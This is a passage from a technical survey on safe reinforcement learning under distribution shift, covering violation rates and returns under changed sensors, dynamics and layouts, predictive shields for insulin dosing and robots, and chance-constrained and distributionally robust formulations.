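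The same kind of error had almost no effect on PointGoal or CarGoal. With an error of 0.06, the TRPO-Lagrangian policies kept their returns, and their violation probabilities stayed at about 2% and 3%. A policy can therefore be insensitive to one level of observation error and fail at its task under another.

### Old measurements

Delays also make sensor readings wrong. Gu, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Gymnasium*, include both sensor noise and time delays among the causes of inaccurate observations. If a car approaches a wall at 10 metres per second and its distance reading is 0.1 seconds old, the wall is a metre closer than the reading shows. During an approach, the delayed reading always overstates the distance, and the error grows with speed. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for Control Systems with Time Delays* (2026) warns that outdated measurements can lead to constraint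 violations even when nominal performance is acceptable.

Delay did not have this effect in the CarGoal experiments. GS and colleagues delayed the car's actions by five steps, so each action responded to an old state. The TRPO-Lagrangian policy lost 20% of its return, but its violation probability went from 3.0% to 2.6%, a difference that could be due to chance. For unconstrained PPO, violations fell from 19.5% to 12.4%. Delay harmed return more than safety, the reverse of what random noise did in Drone-Run.

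Action delay does more harm when a robot has to balance. Chen and colleagues compared five training methods on a simulated humanoid, and the two policies with the highest task scores survived only about a quarter of the time under action delay. For a one-legged hopping robot, delay cut the task score by about two-thirds, because late corrections lead to falls. A fall both breaks a safety requirement and ends the task, so safety and return get worse together.

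When an unsafe event doesn't interrupt the task, the task score can fail to reflect it at all. Chen and colleagues also trained a simulated arm to open a drawer while limiting the cost of pushing its joints too far. Two methods both reached 99.6% task performance, but one kept its cost within budget in 84% of episodes and the other in none.

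## What happens to violations and return when the dynamics change?

When the dynamics change, a policy's observations can stay correct while its actions have different effects. A heavier car's sensors still measure its distance to a wall correctly, but the car takes longer to stop. GS and colleagues tested changes of this kind on the CarGoal policies from their sensor experiments.

### Mass and friction

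They independently multiplied the car's mass and friction by 0.75, 1 or 1.25, giving eight altered cars and the normal one, and ran 10,000 episodes with each. An episode again counted as a violation if its cost exceeded 100. They also recorded how often each policy failed its task.

| Policy | Task failures, normal car | Task failures, altered cars | Violations, normal car | Violations, altered cars | Violation ratio |
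|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0% | 0% to 0.02% | 19.9% | 18.2% to 21.6% | 0.91 to 1.09 |
| TRPO | 0% | 0% | 20.1% | 17.4% to 21.9% | 0.87 to 1.09 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 10.2% | 6.7% to 14.7% | 4.3% | 3.7% to 4.4% | 0.86 to 1.01 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 1.7% | 1.4% to 2.0% | 3.2% | 2.7% to 3.5% | 0.85 to 1.10 |

Violations became at most about 10% more common in any altered car. The unconstrained policies, PPO and TRPO, already broke the limit in a fifth of episodes, so no shift could have multiplied their rate by more than about five. The two Lagrangian policies started at 3% to 4%, so their rates could have risen more than 20-fold, but they hardly changed either.

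GS and colleagues ran 10,000 episodes per car, which was enough to reveal a big increase in violations and gave them about an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 3.2% to 3.9%. Some of the smaller differences are probably sampling error. PPO-Lagrangian had violation rates of 3.7% and 4.3% in two batches of 10,000 episodes with the normal car, a ratio of 1.15 with no shift in dynamics.

Friction did affect the unconstrained policies. Averaged over the three masses, PPO's violation probability was 18.6% with low friction and 21.5% with high friction, so each extra 1% of friction made violations about 0.3% more common. By contrast, the 2% stronger motor in the earlier speed example made violations 16 times as common, because that robot operated just below its limit. The CarGoal car breaks its limit only by spending many steps among hazards, and it gets new readings of its motion and surroundings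 at every step, so it can probably correct for a change in its weight or grip before the cost reaches 100.

Changing the dynamics affected PPO-Lagrangian's task performance more than its safety. At normal mass, lower friction raised task failures from 10.2% to 14.5%, while violations fell from 4.3% to 3.9%.

GS and colleagues also drew new physical parameters at random for every episode, at three levels of randomisation. For the TRPO-Lagrangian policy, they reported return as well:

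| Randomisation level | Return | Mean cost | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 23.6 | 28.9 | 3.1% |
| 0.10 | 23.3 | 29.7 | 3.1% |
| 0.25 | 22.8 | 28.9 | 2.7% |
| 0.50 | 20.9 | 30.4 | 3.6% |

At the highest level, return fell by 11%. Violations became 15% more common, but that increase is small enough to be due to chance. A developer monitoring return would have noticed this shift well before one counting violations.

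GS and colleagues approve a policy if the upper confidence bound on its overall failure rate, which combines task failures and violations, is at most 5%. Under this test, the TRPO-Lagrangian policy's approval status changed for no good reason. It failed in the normal environment, with a bound of 5.1%, but passed at a randomisation level of 0.25, with a bound of 4.8%.

### A new layout

The same policies responded very differently when GS and colleagues rearranged the course and left the car's physics alone. This changes the starting state rather than the dynamics, but it helps explain why mass and friction mattered so little. The experiment used two rearrangements, labelled mild and hard.

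| Policy | Task failures: normal, mild, hard | Violations: normal, mild, hard |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0%, 0%, 0% | 20%, 91%, 68% |
| TRPO | 0%, 0%, 0% | 20%, 95%, 67% |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 10%, 62%, 46% | 3.7%, 1.5%, 3.8% |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 1.6%, 14%, 11% | 3.0%, 4.8%, 4.7% |

PPO's violations became 4.7 times as common under the mild rearrangement, close to the maximum possible, yet it never failed the task in 10,000 episodes. The car's violations therefore seem to depend much more on where the hazards are than on how the car handles. The two constrained policies mostly stayed within the limit and failed the task instead.

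But a task failure rate of zero does not prove that return stayed high. On PointGoal, a policy fails only if it never reaches the goal. When GS and colleagues added 10% uniform noise to PPO's observations and actions on that task, return fell 86%, from about 26 to 3.7, while task failures rose only from 0% to 9.6%. The PPO car may also have lost return on the rearranged courses without failing the task.

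### Rare violations and noisy motors

Unlike the CarGoal policies, whose violations were not rare even before the shift, the TRPO-Lagrangian policy for the speed-limited ant had no violations in 10,000 normal episodes. GS and colleagues added random noise to the ant's motor commands, leaving its mass and friction unchanged. This works like a change in dynamics, because the same command in the same state now leads to a different range of next states.

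| Noise, as a share of the command range | Return | Mean cost | Task failures | Violations in 10,000 episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,863 | 29.7 | 0.8% | 0 |
| Uniform, 5% | 2,560 | 43.2 | 3.3% | 8 |
| Uniform, 10% | 1,956 | 28.3 | 16% | 3 |
| Gaussian, 5% | 2,069 | 31.2 | 13% | 8 |
| Gaussian, 10% | 1,198 | 18.6 | 36% | 0 |

Uniform noise of 5% lowered return by 11% and produced eight violations, compared with none without the noise. If violations were equally common in both conditions, the chance of all eight occurring in the same one would be less than 1%, so the increase is probably real, but its size is very uncertain. Dividing the lower confidence limit for eight violations by the upper limit for none gives a ratio only slightly above 1, and the true ratio could be in the hundreds.

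Stronger noise did not produce more violations. The ant ran more slowly and failed more often, which kept it under the speed limit. At the strongest noise level, the violation count was back at zero and return was 58% lower than with no noise.

The same 5% uniform noise had almost no effect on the TRPO-Lagrangian policy on PointGoal. Its return stayed at 21.7 and its violation probability rose from 2.1% to 2.2%.

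### New patients

In the diabetes experiments of Kwon and colleagues, the dynamics are a patient's metabolism. The simulated patient may or may not follow the policy's recommendations. The policy observes glucose readings, recent insulin and recent meals, but not the patient's sensitivity to insulin or how fast the body absorbs it.

The experiments covered eight safe RL algorithms, three types of treatment and three age groups. For each combination of treatment and age group, Kwon and colleagues trained a policy on one patient and tested it on nine others. They measured *time in range*, the percentage of time that glucose stays between 70 and 180 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL). They also calculated a *risk index*, the average of a score for how dangerous each glucose level is. The score is zero at about 112 mg/dL, nearly 8 at either end of the range, and about 22 at both 50 and 250, so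 a fall of 20 below the range counts as much as a rise of 70 above it.

| Algorithm | Time in range, training patient | Time in range, new patients | Ratio of time out of range | Rise in risk index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 87.3% | 76.7% | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| CUP | 89.4% | 77.7% | 2.1 | 2.6 |
| FOCOPS | 88.1% | 75.4% | 2.1 | 2.8 |
| CRPO | 84.9% | 74.5% | 1.7 | 2.0 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 85.3% | 75.2% | 1.7 | 2.2 |
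| RCPO | 83.0% | 74.1% | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 82.8% | 74.4% | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| PCPO | 36.7% | 38.8% | 1.0 | −0.4 |

Seven of the eight algorithms lost between 8 and 13 percentage points of time in range. On the training patients, all seven had met Kwon and colleagues' safety targets of more than 80% time in range and a risk index below 5. On the new patients, none of the seven met either target. The eighth, PCPO, controlled glucose so badly on its training patient that its time in range had little room to fall.

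Keeping glucose in range is both the task and the safety requirement, so these results do not show violations rising while return stays steady. CUP's time in range fell by 13% of its original value, and its time out of range rose by 110%. Both figures describe the same change of 11.7 percentage points, and the second is larger only because the policy originally spent much less time out of range than in range.

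Episode length also changed along with physiology. Training episodes lasted one simulated day and test episodes lasted seven, so errors had longer to build up. Both measures are averages over time, so they don't give the probability that a patient's glucose becomes dangerously low during an episode, which is closer to the rare event a clinician would worry about.

### A shield that predicts glucose

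Kwon and colleagues then added a *shield*, a program that checks a policy's proposed actions before they take effect. It works without retraining the policy:

1. A neural network predicts glucose by combining several learned patterns of metabolism. It weights them according to how the current patient has responded so far.
2. The shield takes the insulin doses that the policy considers most likely and pairs each with every possible meal recommendation.
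3. It predicts the patient's glucose for each pair and makes a pair less likely if glucose would fall below 80 mg/dL or rise too high.
4. If glucose is already below 60, the shield blocks insulin and recommends carbohydrates, whatever the network predicts.

The 80 mg/dL threshold leaves a margin of 10 mg/dL above the clinical limit of 70. The network's average error over two hours was 2.8 mg/dL. Kwon and colleagues prove that if the probability that the network overestimates glucose by more than the margin is at most $\alpha$, any permitted action keeps glucose above 70 throughout the prediction period with probability at least $1-\alpha$.

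This guarantee covers one prediction period and holds only if the network is equally reliable on the new patient. A week contains 84 two-hour periods. If each had an independent 1% chance of low glucose, the chance of low glucose at least once in the week would be 57%.

The shield worked best for patients with type 2 diabetes who used insulin pumps. It raised PPO-Lagrangian's time in range from 79% to 93%, which cut time out of range by two-thirds, and raised CPO's from 82% to 95%. In type 1 diabetes, six algorithms gained between 3 and 8 points, while CUP and PCPO lost a little. For type 2 patients without pumps, the shield raised PPO-Lagrangian's time in range by 4.5 points but made glucose more variable.

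A simpler shield with fixed rules often made glucose control worse. When glucose was high, it gave large insulin doses that pushed glucose too low. The low glucose then triggered meal recommendations, which pushed it up again. But the fixed rules sometimes worked better than the predictive shield with very poor policies such as PCPO, because the predictive shield can only choose among actions the policy proposes.

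### Hidden physics

A shield that estimates the dynamics can also protect robots. In *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts*, Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues (2025) varied gravity, mass, friction, damping and inertia in eight simulated robot tasks. In training, they multiplied each by a random factor between 0.3 and 1.7. In testing, they used factors between 0.15 and 0.3 or between 1.7 and 2.5, and added obstacles.

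CPO and Saute, the safest existing algorithms in these tests, kept violations low but earned little return. Saute includes the remaining safety budget in the policy's inputs. The other existing algorithms gave inconsistent results across tasks and training runs, although all of them received the true physical parameters as inputs. Combining the new shield with a training penalty for risky actions kept violations low and return high on most tasks. The tests changed the physics and the number of obstacles together, so the results don't show how much harm the change in physics caused by itself.

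Violations were common even in training, where the cost limit was zero. RCPO, the algorithm the new method builds on, had violations in 0.6% to 2.5% of steps, depending on the task. PPO-Lagrangian had them in up to 13% of steps, on a task where a simple robot follows a circle. On that task, the training penalty at its strongest setting cut violations to 2.2% of steps and reduced return by 16%.

The shield's guarantee also concerns the share of unsafe steps. The shield predicts the next state for several candidate actions and adds a safety margin that grows when its recent predictions have been poor. If its prediction errors exceed the margin at most 2% of the time and a safe action is always available, at most 2% of steps are unsafe on average. That still allows 20 unsafe steps in an episode of 1,000, so the guarantee does little to rule out a collision in any given episode.

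### Changing traffic

*Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning under Nonstationarity via Adaptive Safety Constraints* (Tomashevskiy, 2026) again simulates a car merging into changing traffic, but also varies the sensor noise. Tomashevskiy compared an unconstrained policy with two methods that restrict its actions. One applies fixed limits, and the other tightens its limits when it predicts more dangerous traffic.

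| Method | Mean violation count | Mean reward |
|---|---|---|
| No constraints | 165 | 178 |
| Fixed constraints | 4.8 | 119 |
| Adaptive constraints | 1.6 | 110 |

Fixed limits removed 97% of violations but reduced reward by a third. Adapting the limits to traffic conditions removed two-thirds of the remaining violations and reduced reward by a further 8%. This is worthwhile if violations are serious, but it requires knowing the conditions. The method read them directly from the simulator, whereas a real car would have to estimate them and would sometimes be wrong.

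All three methods ran in the same changing traffic, so the comparison measures how well each constraint worked but not how much the changes raised violations. The results are also violation counts over a whole run, and even the best method averaged more than one.

### Familiar rules, unfamiliar levels

A policy can become dangerous without any change in the physics. In 2019, OATML, a machine-learning group at Oxford, trained policies on a limited number of game levels and tested them on new levels of the same kind. Some policies that were perfect on the training levels fell into lava on the new ones.

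The first game was a simple grid. Averaging the predictions of nine networks reduced deaths there, as did a separate network that blocked moves it classified as dangerous. Neither method reduced the share of levels the policy solved.

Averaging five networks did not significantly improve results in CoinRun, a more complicated game with running and jumping. A jump can take about five steps to land in lava, and the character can't change direction in the air. OATML suspected that averaging made things worse by mixing actions from different plans. Disagreement between the networks still helped predict deaths a few steps ahead, especially when the policies had trained on only ten levels.

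### How the results compare

The table gives the change in return, or the nearest available measure, beside the change in violations.

| Study | Shift | Change in return or task success | Change in violations | Low starting rate? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GS and colleagues, CarGoal | Mass and friction, up to 25% either way | Task failures almost unchanged for three of four policies | Ratio 0.85 to 1.10 | No, 3% to 20% |
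| GS and colleagues, CarGoal | Random physics, highest level | Return down 11% | Ratio 1.15, possibly chance | No, 3% |
| GS and colleagues, CarGoal with PPO | Mild change of layout | No task failures, before or after | Ratio 4.7 | No, 20% |
| GS and colleagues, ant | Uniform motor noise, 5% | Return down 11% | From 0 to 8 in 10,000 | Yes |
| Kwon and colleagues, diabetes | New patients, longer episodes | Time in range down 8 to 13 points for seven of eight algorithms | Time out of range up 1.5 to 2.1 times | No, 11% to 17% of the time |
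| Kwon and colleagues, robots | More extreme physics, more obstacles | Low return for the safest existing algorithms | Inconsistent for most others | No, 0.6% to 13% of steps for two algorithms |
| Tomashevskiy, driving | Changing traffic and sensor noise | Compares methods, not environments | Compares methods, not environments | Unknown |
| OATML, games | New levels, same physics | Fewer levels solved than in training | Deaths after perfect training | Yes, on the training levels |

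Only the layout change greatly multiplied violations while apparently leaving the task intact, but it didn't change the physics, and the violations weren't rare. The ant comes closest to the pattern the probability calculations describe, but it lost a noticeable amount of return and had only eight violations. Changes in mass and friction had little effect on violations, random physics reduced return more clearly than safety, and the new patients made both worse.

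These experiments leave largely untested whether changed dynamics multiply rare violations while return barely moves, because almost all of them started from policies that violated their limits often. More episodes alone would not fix this. GS and colleagues ran 90,000 episodes for each policy across the nine combinations of mass and friction. Split between two environments, that many episodes would be enough to detect a fourfold rise from a violation rate of 1 in 10,000, but their CarGoal policies broke the limit at least 270 times as often as that starting rate.

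The mass and friction episodes would be more informative if they were rescored against a higher cost limit. When GS and colleagues tried different limits in their mildest noise tests on CarGoal, the average upper bound on the TRPO-Lagrangian policy's overall failure rate was 5.2% at a limit of 100, 2.3% at 250 and 1.9% at 750. The small difference between the last two suggests that only about 0.3% of episodes had a cost above 250. Violations would be much rarer at a limit of 250, and 10,000 episodes per car would be enough to detect a doubling.

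## Does a chance constraint still hold after a shift?

Most of the policies in these experiments were trained with a limit on expected cost, which still allows the probability of a violation to vary. A chance constraint limits that probability directly. The designer can tighten its risk level when a shift is likely, but the constraint alone doesn't make a policy robust.

### One step or a whole episode

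Lu and Yi write the constraint for the total cost of an episode as

$$\mathbb{P}_{P,\pi,\mu}\Big(\sum_t \gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)\le d\Big)\ge 1-\delta ,$$

where $P$ stands for the dynamics, $\mu$ for the distribution of starting states and $\gamma$ for the discount factor. With $d=25$ and $\delta=0.001$, at most one episode in 1,000 may cost more than 25. Lu and Yi let the policy's actions depend on information about the episode so far as well as on the current state. A car that has already used 24 of its 25 units can then drive more cautiously than one that has used none.

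When the aim is to stay inside a safe set, a designer can limit the risk of each step or the risk of the whole episode. A limit of 0.0001 per step sounds strict, but an episode may have 1,000 steps. The *union bound* links the two:

$$\mathbb{P}(\text{violation in the episode})\le\sum_t\mathbb{P}(\text{violation at step }t).$$

If a chance constraint limits the violation probability to 0.01% at each of 1,000 steps, the union bound allows a violation probability of up to 10% per episode. With every step at that limit, the actual probability is about 9.5% if the steps are independent, and it can be as low as 0.01% if all the unsafe steps occur in the same few episodes. To guarantee 0.1% per episode through this bound alone, the designer has to limit the violation probability at each step to one in a million.

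### How training enforces the limit

The simplest method assigns a cost of 1 to every unsafe step and sets the budget for expected total cost to $\delta$. By the union bound, a policy within that budget also satisfies the whole-episode constraint, and any algorithm for expected-cost constraints can train it. But the method is stricter than necessary when unsafe steps cluster. If a typical violation lasts ten steps, a budget of 0.001 forces the violation probability down to 0.0001, and the policy gives up return to be safer than the constraint requires.

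Another approach works with the probability itself. If $w$ stands for the weights of the policy's network, the gradient of the probability of a safe episode is

$$\nabla_w\,\mathbb{P}(\text{safe})=\mathbb{E}\Big[\mathbf{1}(\text{safe})\sum_t\nabla_w\log\pi_w(a_t\mid s_t)\Big].$$

The sum gives the change in weights that would make the episode's actions more likely, and the indicator keeps only the safe episodes. Every action in a safe episode gets the same credit, even if it had no effect on safety, so the estimate is very noisy in long episodes.

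Chen and Paternain (2024), in *Generalized Constraint for Probabilistic Safe Reinforcement Learning*, tried a compromise. Their algorithm adds a bonus to the reward at a step only if that step and the five before it were all safe. The size of the bonus is a *Lagrange multiplier*, $\lambda$, which the algorithm adjusts after each episode:

$$\lambda\leftarrow\max\big\{0,\;\lambda-\eta\,(S-(1-\delta))\big\},$$

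where $S$ is 1 if the whole episode was safe and 0 otherwise, and $\eta$ is a step size. With a target of 95% safe episodes, an unsafe episode raises $\lambda$ by $0.95\eta$ and a safe one lowers it by $0.05\eta$. The two balance when one episode in 20 is unsafe. With a target of 99.99%, a policy at its limit would produce an upward adjustment only once in 10,000 episodes, so the multiplier would take a long time to respond to a problem.

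Chen and Paternain tested this on six simulated tasks with 200-step episodes and a 95% target. Each cell below gives the return, then the share of episodes with a violation.

| Task | No constraint | Bonus for each safe step | Bonus for a safe run of six steps | Whole-episode signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BallRun | 1,336, 100% | 374, 40% | 380, 13% | 3, 39% |
| CarRun | 516, 100% | 241, 44% | 230, 12% | 71, 13% |
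| BallCircle | 204, 83% | 103, 37% | 143, 16% | 18, 19% |
| CarCircle | 86, 45% | 55, 25% | 64, 18% | 27, 4% |
| BallReach | 6.3, 68% | 0.9, 34% | 1.5, 20% | −0.7, 24% |
| CarReach | 4.5, 29% | 1.2, 11% | 1.7, 12% | 0.01, 3% |

Only the whole-episode signal met the 5% limit, and only on CarCircle and CarReach. On CarCircle, its return was 58% lower than with the six-step bonus, and on CarReach almost no return remained. In the other 16 constrained results, the policy was trained to satisfy a chance constraint but violated it even in its training environment.

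### What the guarantee covers

A chance constraint limits the violation probability only under the dynamics it is defined for. In Lu and Yi's definition, the $P$ under the probability sign is the nominal environment, so a policy can meet the constraint there and violate it under other dynamics. As with a budget for expected cost, if a policy's violation probability is already at the limit, any shift that raises it breaks the constraint.

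Chen and Paternain ran all their tests in the training environment, so their results don't show what happens after a shift. The RobustRLlib benchmark from Chen and colleagues does change the environment while keeping a safety limit, but only on expected cost. For chance constraints, calculation is still the best way to estimate the effect of a shift.

### What a stricter level buys

Take the robot from the earlier speed example, whose return is proportional to its speed and whose speed varies with a standard deviation of 0.02 around the target. Any speed above 1 is a violation. Suppose a shift raises the average speed by half a standard deviation, or 0.01:

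| Risk level in training | Fastest target allowed | Violation probability after the shift | Violation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.953 | 0.034 | 3.4 |
| 0.001 | 0.938 | 0.0048 | 4.8 |
| 0.0001 | 0.926 | 0.00064 | 6.4 |
| 0.000001 | 0.905 | 0.00001 | 10.5 |

The robot trained with a limit of 0.0001 has the larger ratio, but after the shift it has about an eighth as many violations as the robot trained with a limit of 0.001. None of the four robots meets its own training limit after the shift, but the robot trained at 0.0001 meets a limit of 0.001.

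Tightening the risk level from 0.001 to 0.0001 lowers return by 1.3%. A designer who knows the size of the shift can instead set the level to 0.00017 in training, which gives a risk of exactly 0.001 after the shift and lowers return by 1.1%.

The loss in return is this small because the tail of a normal distribution falls so fast. Suppose instead that the robot's speed errors follow a power law with index 3, with the same target of 0.938 at a risk level of 0.001. To make violations ten times as rare, the designer must multiply the distance to the limit by 2.15, which cuts return by 7.6%. Making them 1,000 times as rare takes ten times the distance and cuts return by 59%.

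Tightening the constraint also doesn't always lead to a policy that is safer after a shift. Suppose a delivery robot can squeeze through a narrow gap, where its collision probability is 0.001, or cross a ramp, where it is 0.0001. A limit of 0.0001 forces it onto the ramp. If the ramp is icier than in the simulator, the collision probability there may rise to 0.01, while the gap is as safe as before.

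### Covering a whole set of shifts

A designer who doesn't know which shift will occur can require the limit to hold for all distributions within some distance of the nominal one. This is a *distributionally robust chance constraint*:

$$\sup_{Q\in\mathcal{U}}\;Q(\text{violation})\le\alpha ,$$

where $\mathcal{U}$ is the uncertainty set and $\alpha$ is the target, the highest violation probability the designer will accept after the shift.

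This looks much harder to check than an ordinary chance constraint, because the set contains infinitely many distributions. Jiang and Guan (2013), in *Data-driven Chance Constrained Stochastic Program*, prove that for a large family of distances it is the same problem with a smaller number in it. The family, called *$\phi$-divergences*, includes KL, $\chi^2$ and total variation, all of which measure a shift through its likelihood ratios. Under mild conditions, the robust constraint holds exactly when

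$$P_0(\text{violation})\le\alpha' ,$$

where $P_0$ is the nominal distribution and $\alpha'$ is the *perturbed risk level*, which depends only on the target, the type of distance and the radius of the set.

The reason is that the worst distribution in such a set raises the violation probability to a level that depends only on where it started. The designer can therefore run the calculation backwards, from the highest acceptable probability after the shift to the highest acceptable one before it. For a KL radius $\rho$, $\alpha'$ is the solution below $\alpha$ of

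$$\alpha\log\frac{\alpha}{\alpha'}+(1-\alpha)\log\frac{1-\alpha}{1-\alpha'}=\rho .$$

A simple one-dimensional search finds it, so the robust problem is almost no harder to solve than the ordinary one (Wei, 2020, *Tutorials on Advanced Optimization Methods*).

A chance constraint can be much harder to satisfy when it must also hold after a shift. The table gives the level required in training for sets of radius 0.01, with the three distances defined as in the earlier table of worst-case ratios. The last column assumes that the shift moves a normal distribution towards the limit by 0.14 standard deviations, which is also a KL divergence of 0.01.

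| Target after the shift | Total variation 0.01 | KL 0.01 | $\chi^2$ 0.01 | Moving a normal distribution, KL 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0 | 0.0016 | 0.0027 | 0.0068 |
| 0.001 | impossible | 0.00000002 | 0.00005 | 0.00062 |
| 0.0001 | impossible | about $10^{-48}$ | 0.0000005 | 0.000057 |

With a KL bound on the shift, a target violation rate of 1% requires a nominal rate of about 0.16%, which a developer could confirm with roughly 1,900 violation-free episodes. A target of 0.1% would take about 180 million such episodes, and no simulation could confirm the nominal rate required for a target of 0.01%.

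The training levels become so small because rare events contribute little to a KL divergence. Raising a violation probability from $\alpha'$ to a small $\alpha$ adds about $\alpha\log(\alpha/\alpha')$ nats. If $\alpha$ is 0.0001, each factor of $e$ between $\alpha'$ and $\alpha$ adds only 0.0001 nats, so a radius of 0.01 allows about 100 such factors. A KL set is useful only if its radius is roughly at or below the target violation probability. If both are 0.0001, the training level is 0.000016, which is strict but possible.

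The collapse affects return less dramatically if the designer trusts the shape of the tail. In the speed example, a level of 0.00000002 puts the limit 5.5 standard deviations from the average instead of 3.1, and return falls by about 5%. A level of $10^{-48}$ puts the limit 14.6 standard deviations away, and return is 24% lower than at 0.0001. But the calculation assumes that speed is exactly normally distributed almost 15 standard deviations out, where no one has any data.

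### Choosing the radius

A KL radius of 0.01 is not especially cautious. Jiang and Guan describe a standard way to choose a radius that covers the error in a distribution estimated from data. The developer sorts $N$ observations into $B$ bins and sets the radius to

$$\rho=\frac{\chi^2_{B-1,\,0.95}}{2N}$$

for 95% confidence, where the numerator is a value from a standard statistical table. With 30 bins and 2,000 observations, the radius is 0.011. Sampling error alone therefore takes up a radius of 0.01, before any shift occurs. Shrinking it to 0.0001 takes about 213,000 observations.

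In RL, the radius also has to cover a whole episode, over which small differences at each step add up. In Jiang and Guan's theorem, the uncertain quantities, such as investment returns, don't depend on the decision. But in RL, different policies visit different states, so the same worn tyre may produce a small divergence under a slow policy and a large one under a fast policy. A designer therefore needs a radius that holds for every policy the algorithm might choose.

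Jiang and Guan tested their method on share portfolios between 2008 and 2011, when the financial crisis made past returns a poor predictor of future ones. In each of 100 trials, they chose four of 30 assets at random and rebalanced the portfolio every 30 trading days, using data from the previous 2,000 days. They compared a KL-type constraint with one that covers all distributions whose mean and covariance are close to the estimates, and with a rule that only maximised past average return.

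| Method | Average final wealth | Standard deviation | Tenth percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL-type chance constraint | 1.12 | 0.19 | 0.97 |
| Mean-and-covariance chance constraint | 1.01 | 0.17 | 0.82 |
| Highest past average return | 0.99 | 0.51 | 0.50 |

Caution didn't reduce returns here, because the assets with the best record did badly in the crisis. The mean-and-covariance constraint did worse on average than the KL constraint. The survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization* explains that mean-and-covariance constraints tend to be very conservative because very different distributions can share the same mean and covariance, so the set includes many implausible ones. The experiment has no portfolio with an ordinary chance constraint, so we can't tell how much of the benefit came from robustness and how much from limiting risk at all. The results also don't include how often each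 portfolio missed its targets.

### Why the choice of distance matters so much

Heinlein, Alamo and Lucia compared distances on a problem with 25 possible normal distributions and a target of 1%. The table below gives their perturbed risk levels. The last column, calculated separately, gives the smallest shift of a normal distribution for which a set that includes the shifted distribution would require a risk level of exactly zero.

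| Distance | Perturbed risk level | Movement that requires a level of zero |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded likelihood ratio | 0.0049 | none |
| $\chi^2$ | 0.0003 | none |
| KL | 0 | none |
| Hellinger | 0 | 0.20 standard deviations |
| Total variation | 0 | 0.025 standard deviations |

For total variation, the perturbed level is the target minus the distance. Moving a normal distribution by a fortieth of its standard deviation gives a distance of 0.01, which reduces a 1% target to zero. With the *Hellinger distance*, which compares the square roots of two densities, the distribution can move somewhat further before the level reaches zero. Under both measures, a shift can create violations where there were none, so beyond a certain radius even a policy that never fails in the nominal environment can't satisfy the constraint.

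Under KL, the perturbed level is never exactly zero. The zero in the comparison is rounded from about 0.00000000002, which no developer could verify either. The $\chi^2$ divergence gives a larger level because it squares the likelihood ratio, so a shift that concentrates on a few rare outcomes uses up the radius much faster.

If the likelihood ratio can't exceed $B$, a shift can make violations at most $B$ times as probable. Keeping their probability below the perturbed level $\alpha/B$ before the shift therefore keeps it below $\alpha$ afterwards. For a target of 0.01, a perturbed level of 0.0049 corresponds to a $B$ of about 2. The same $B$ would turn a target of 0.0001 into 0.000049, so the bound stays useful however rare the violation is.

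This requires the designer to assume that the real distribution's tail is no heavier than the reference distribution's. That assumption fails even for the half-deviation shift in the braking example.

One way around the problem is to check the constraint against a wider normal distribution, with the original average but a standard deviation 25% larger. No outcome is then more than 1.56 times as probable after the shift of half a standard deviation as it is under the wider distribution. Holding the violation probability to 0.000064 under the wider distribution therefore keeps it at or below 0.0001 after the shift. This puts the limit 4.79 original standard deviations from the average, compared with 3.72 without any protection and 4.22 if the designer knew the shift exactly. In the speed example, using the wider distribution lowers return by 2.3%, about twice as much as knowing the shift exactly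 would.

Even a wider normal distribution doesn't protect against a power-law tail. If the real system occasionally produces errors far larger than any in the reference, the bound fails in the region where violations happen.

### Sets that allow unseen outcomes

Both KL and $\chi^2$ sets have another weakness when the reference distribution is a list of recorded episodes. Distributions in the set can reweight those episodes but can't add new ones. If 1,000 test runs include no collision, the collision probability is zero under every distribution in the set. The robust constraint then holds for every target and every radius, although by the rule of three, the true probability could be as high as 0.3%. Wei adds that a KL set around recorded data excludes every continuous distribution, and the true distribution may well be continuous.

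The *Wasserstein distance* measures how far outcomes move rather than how much their probabilities change. It is the smallest average distance that outcomes must move to turn one distribution into the other. If a worn tyre makes every run stop one centimetre closer to the wall, the distance is one centimetre, even if no recorded run stopped at the new positions.

Chen, Kuhn and Wiesemann (2018), in *Data-Driven Chance Constrained Programs over Wasserstein Balls*, prove a simple test for a chance constraint over such a set. Sort the $N$ recorded outcomes by their distance to the nearest unsafe outcome, starting with the closest. For a positive radius $r$, the constraint holds exactly when

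$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{\alpha N}\text{distance}_i\ge r .$$

Suppose a developer records 1,000 stopping points and has a target collision rate of 1%. Only the ten runs that stopped closest to the wall matter. If they stopped an average of 50 centimetres from it, moving all ten into the wall takes 500 centimetres in total, or half a centimetre when averaged over all 1,000 runs. The constraint therefore holds for any radius up to half a centimetre. A policy can now fail without any collisions in the test, because near misses count against it.

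Rearranged, the formula requires the closest fraction $\alpha$ of runs to be, on average, at least $r/\alpha$ away from the wall. With a radius of one centimetre, that distance is one metre for a target of 1% and ten metres for a target of 0.1%. Each tenfold reduction in the target requires ten times the distance, a larger increase than for the power-law tail above.

For the normally distributed car, a Wasserstein set large enough to include the half-standard-deviation shift requires the wall to be about 53 standard deviations away to meet a 1% target. If the designer knew that every run would move by half a standard deviation, 2.8 would be enough. The difference is so large because the set also includes distributions in which 1% of runs move 50 standard deviations towards the wall and the rest don't move at all. Worn tyres don't cause shifts like this, although a sudden brake failure might.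 A designer who can rule out such failures can instead limit how far any single run may move, and the extra distance needed is then equal to that limit.

The test also depends on a measure of distance that suits the system. For a stopping point, centimetres are a natural choice. For a whole episode, the recorded outcome might be a long list of gusts, sensor errors and tyre conditions, and the designer has to decide how large a change in wind is equivalent to a given change in grip. In RL, the recorded runs also change whenever the policy does, so the designer has to collect new ones and measure their distances again during training.

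## Does constraining CVaR make safety hold up better under a shift?

With a budget of 25, a chance constraint treats an episode that costs 26 the same as one that costs 1,000. A CVaR constraint also accounts for how far the worst episodes exceed the budget. CVaR at level $\alpha$ is the average cost of the costliest fraction $\alpha$ of episodes, so at $\alpha=0.1$ and a budget of 25, the worst tenth of episodes may cost at most 25 on average.

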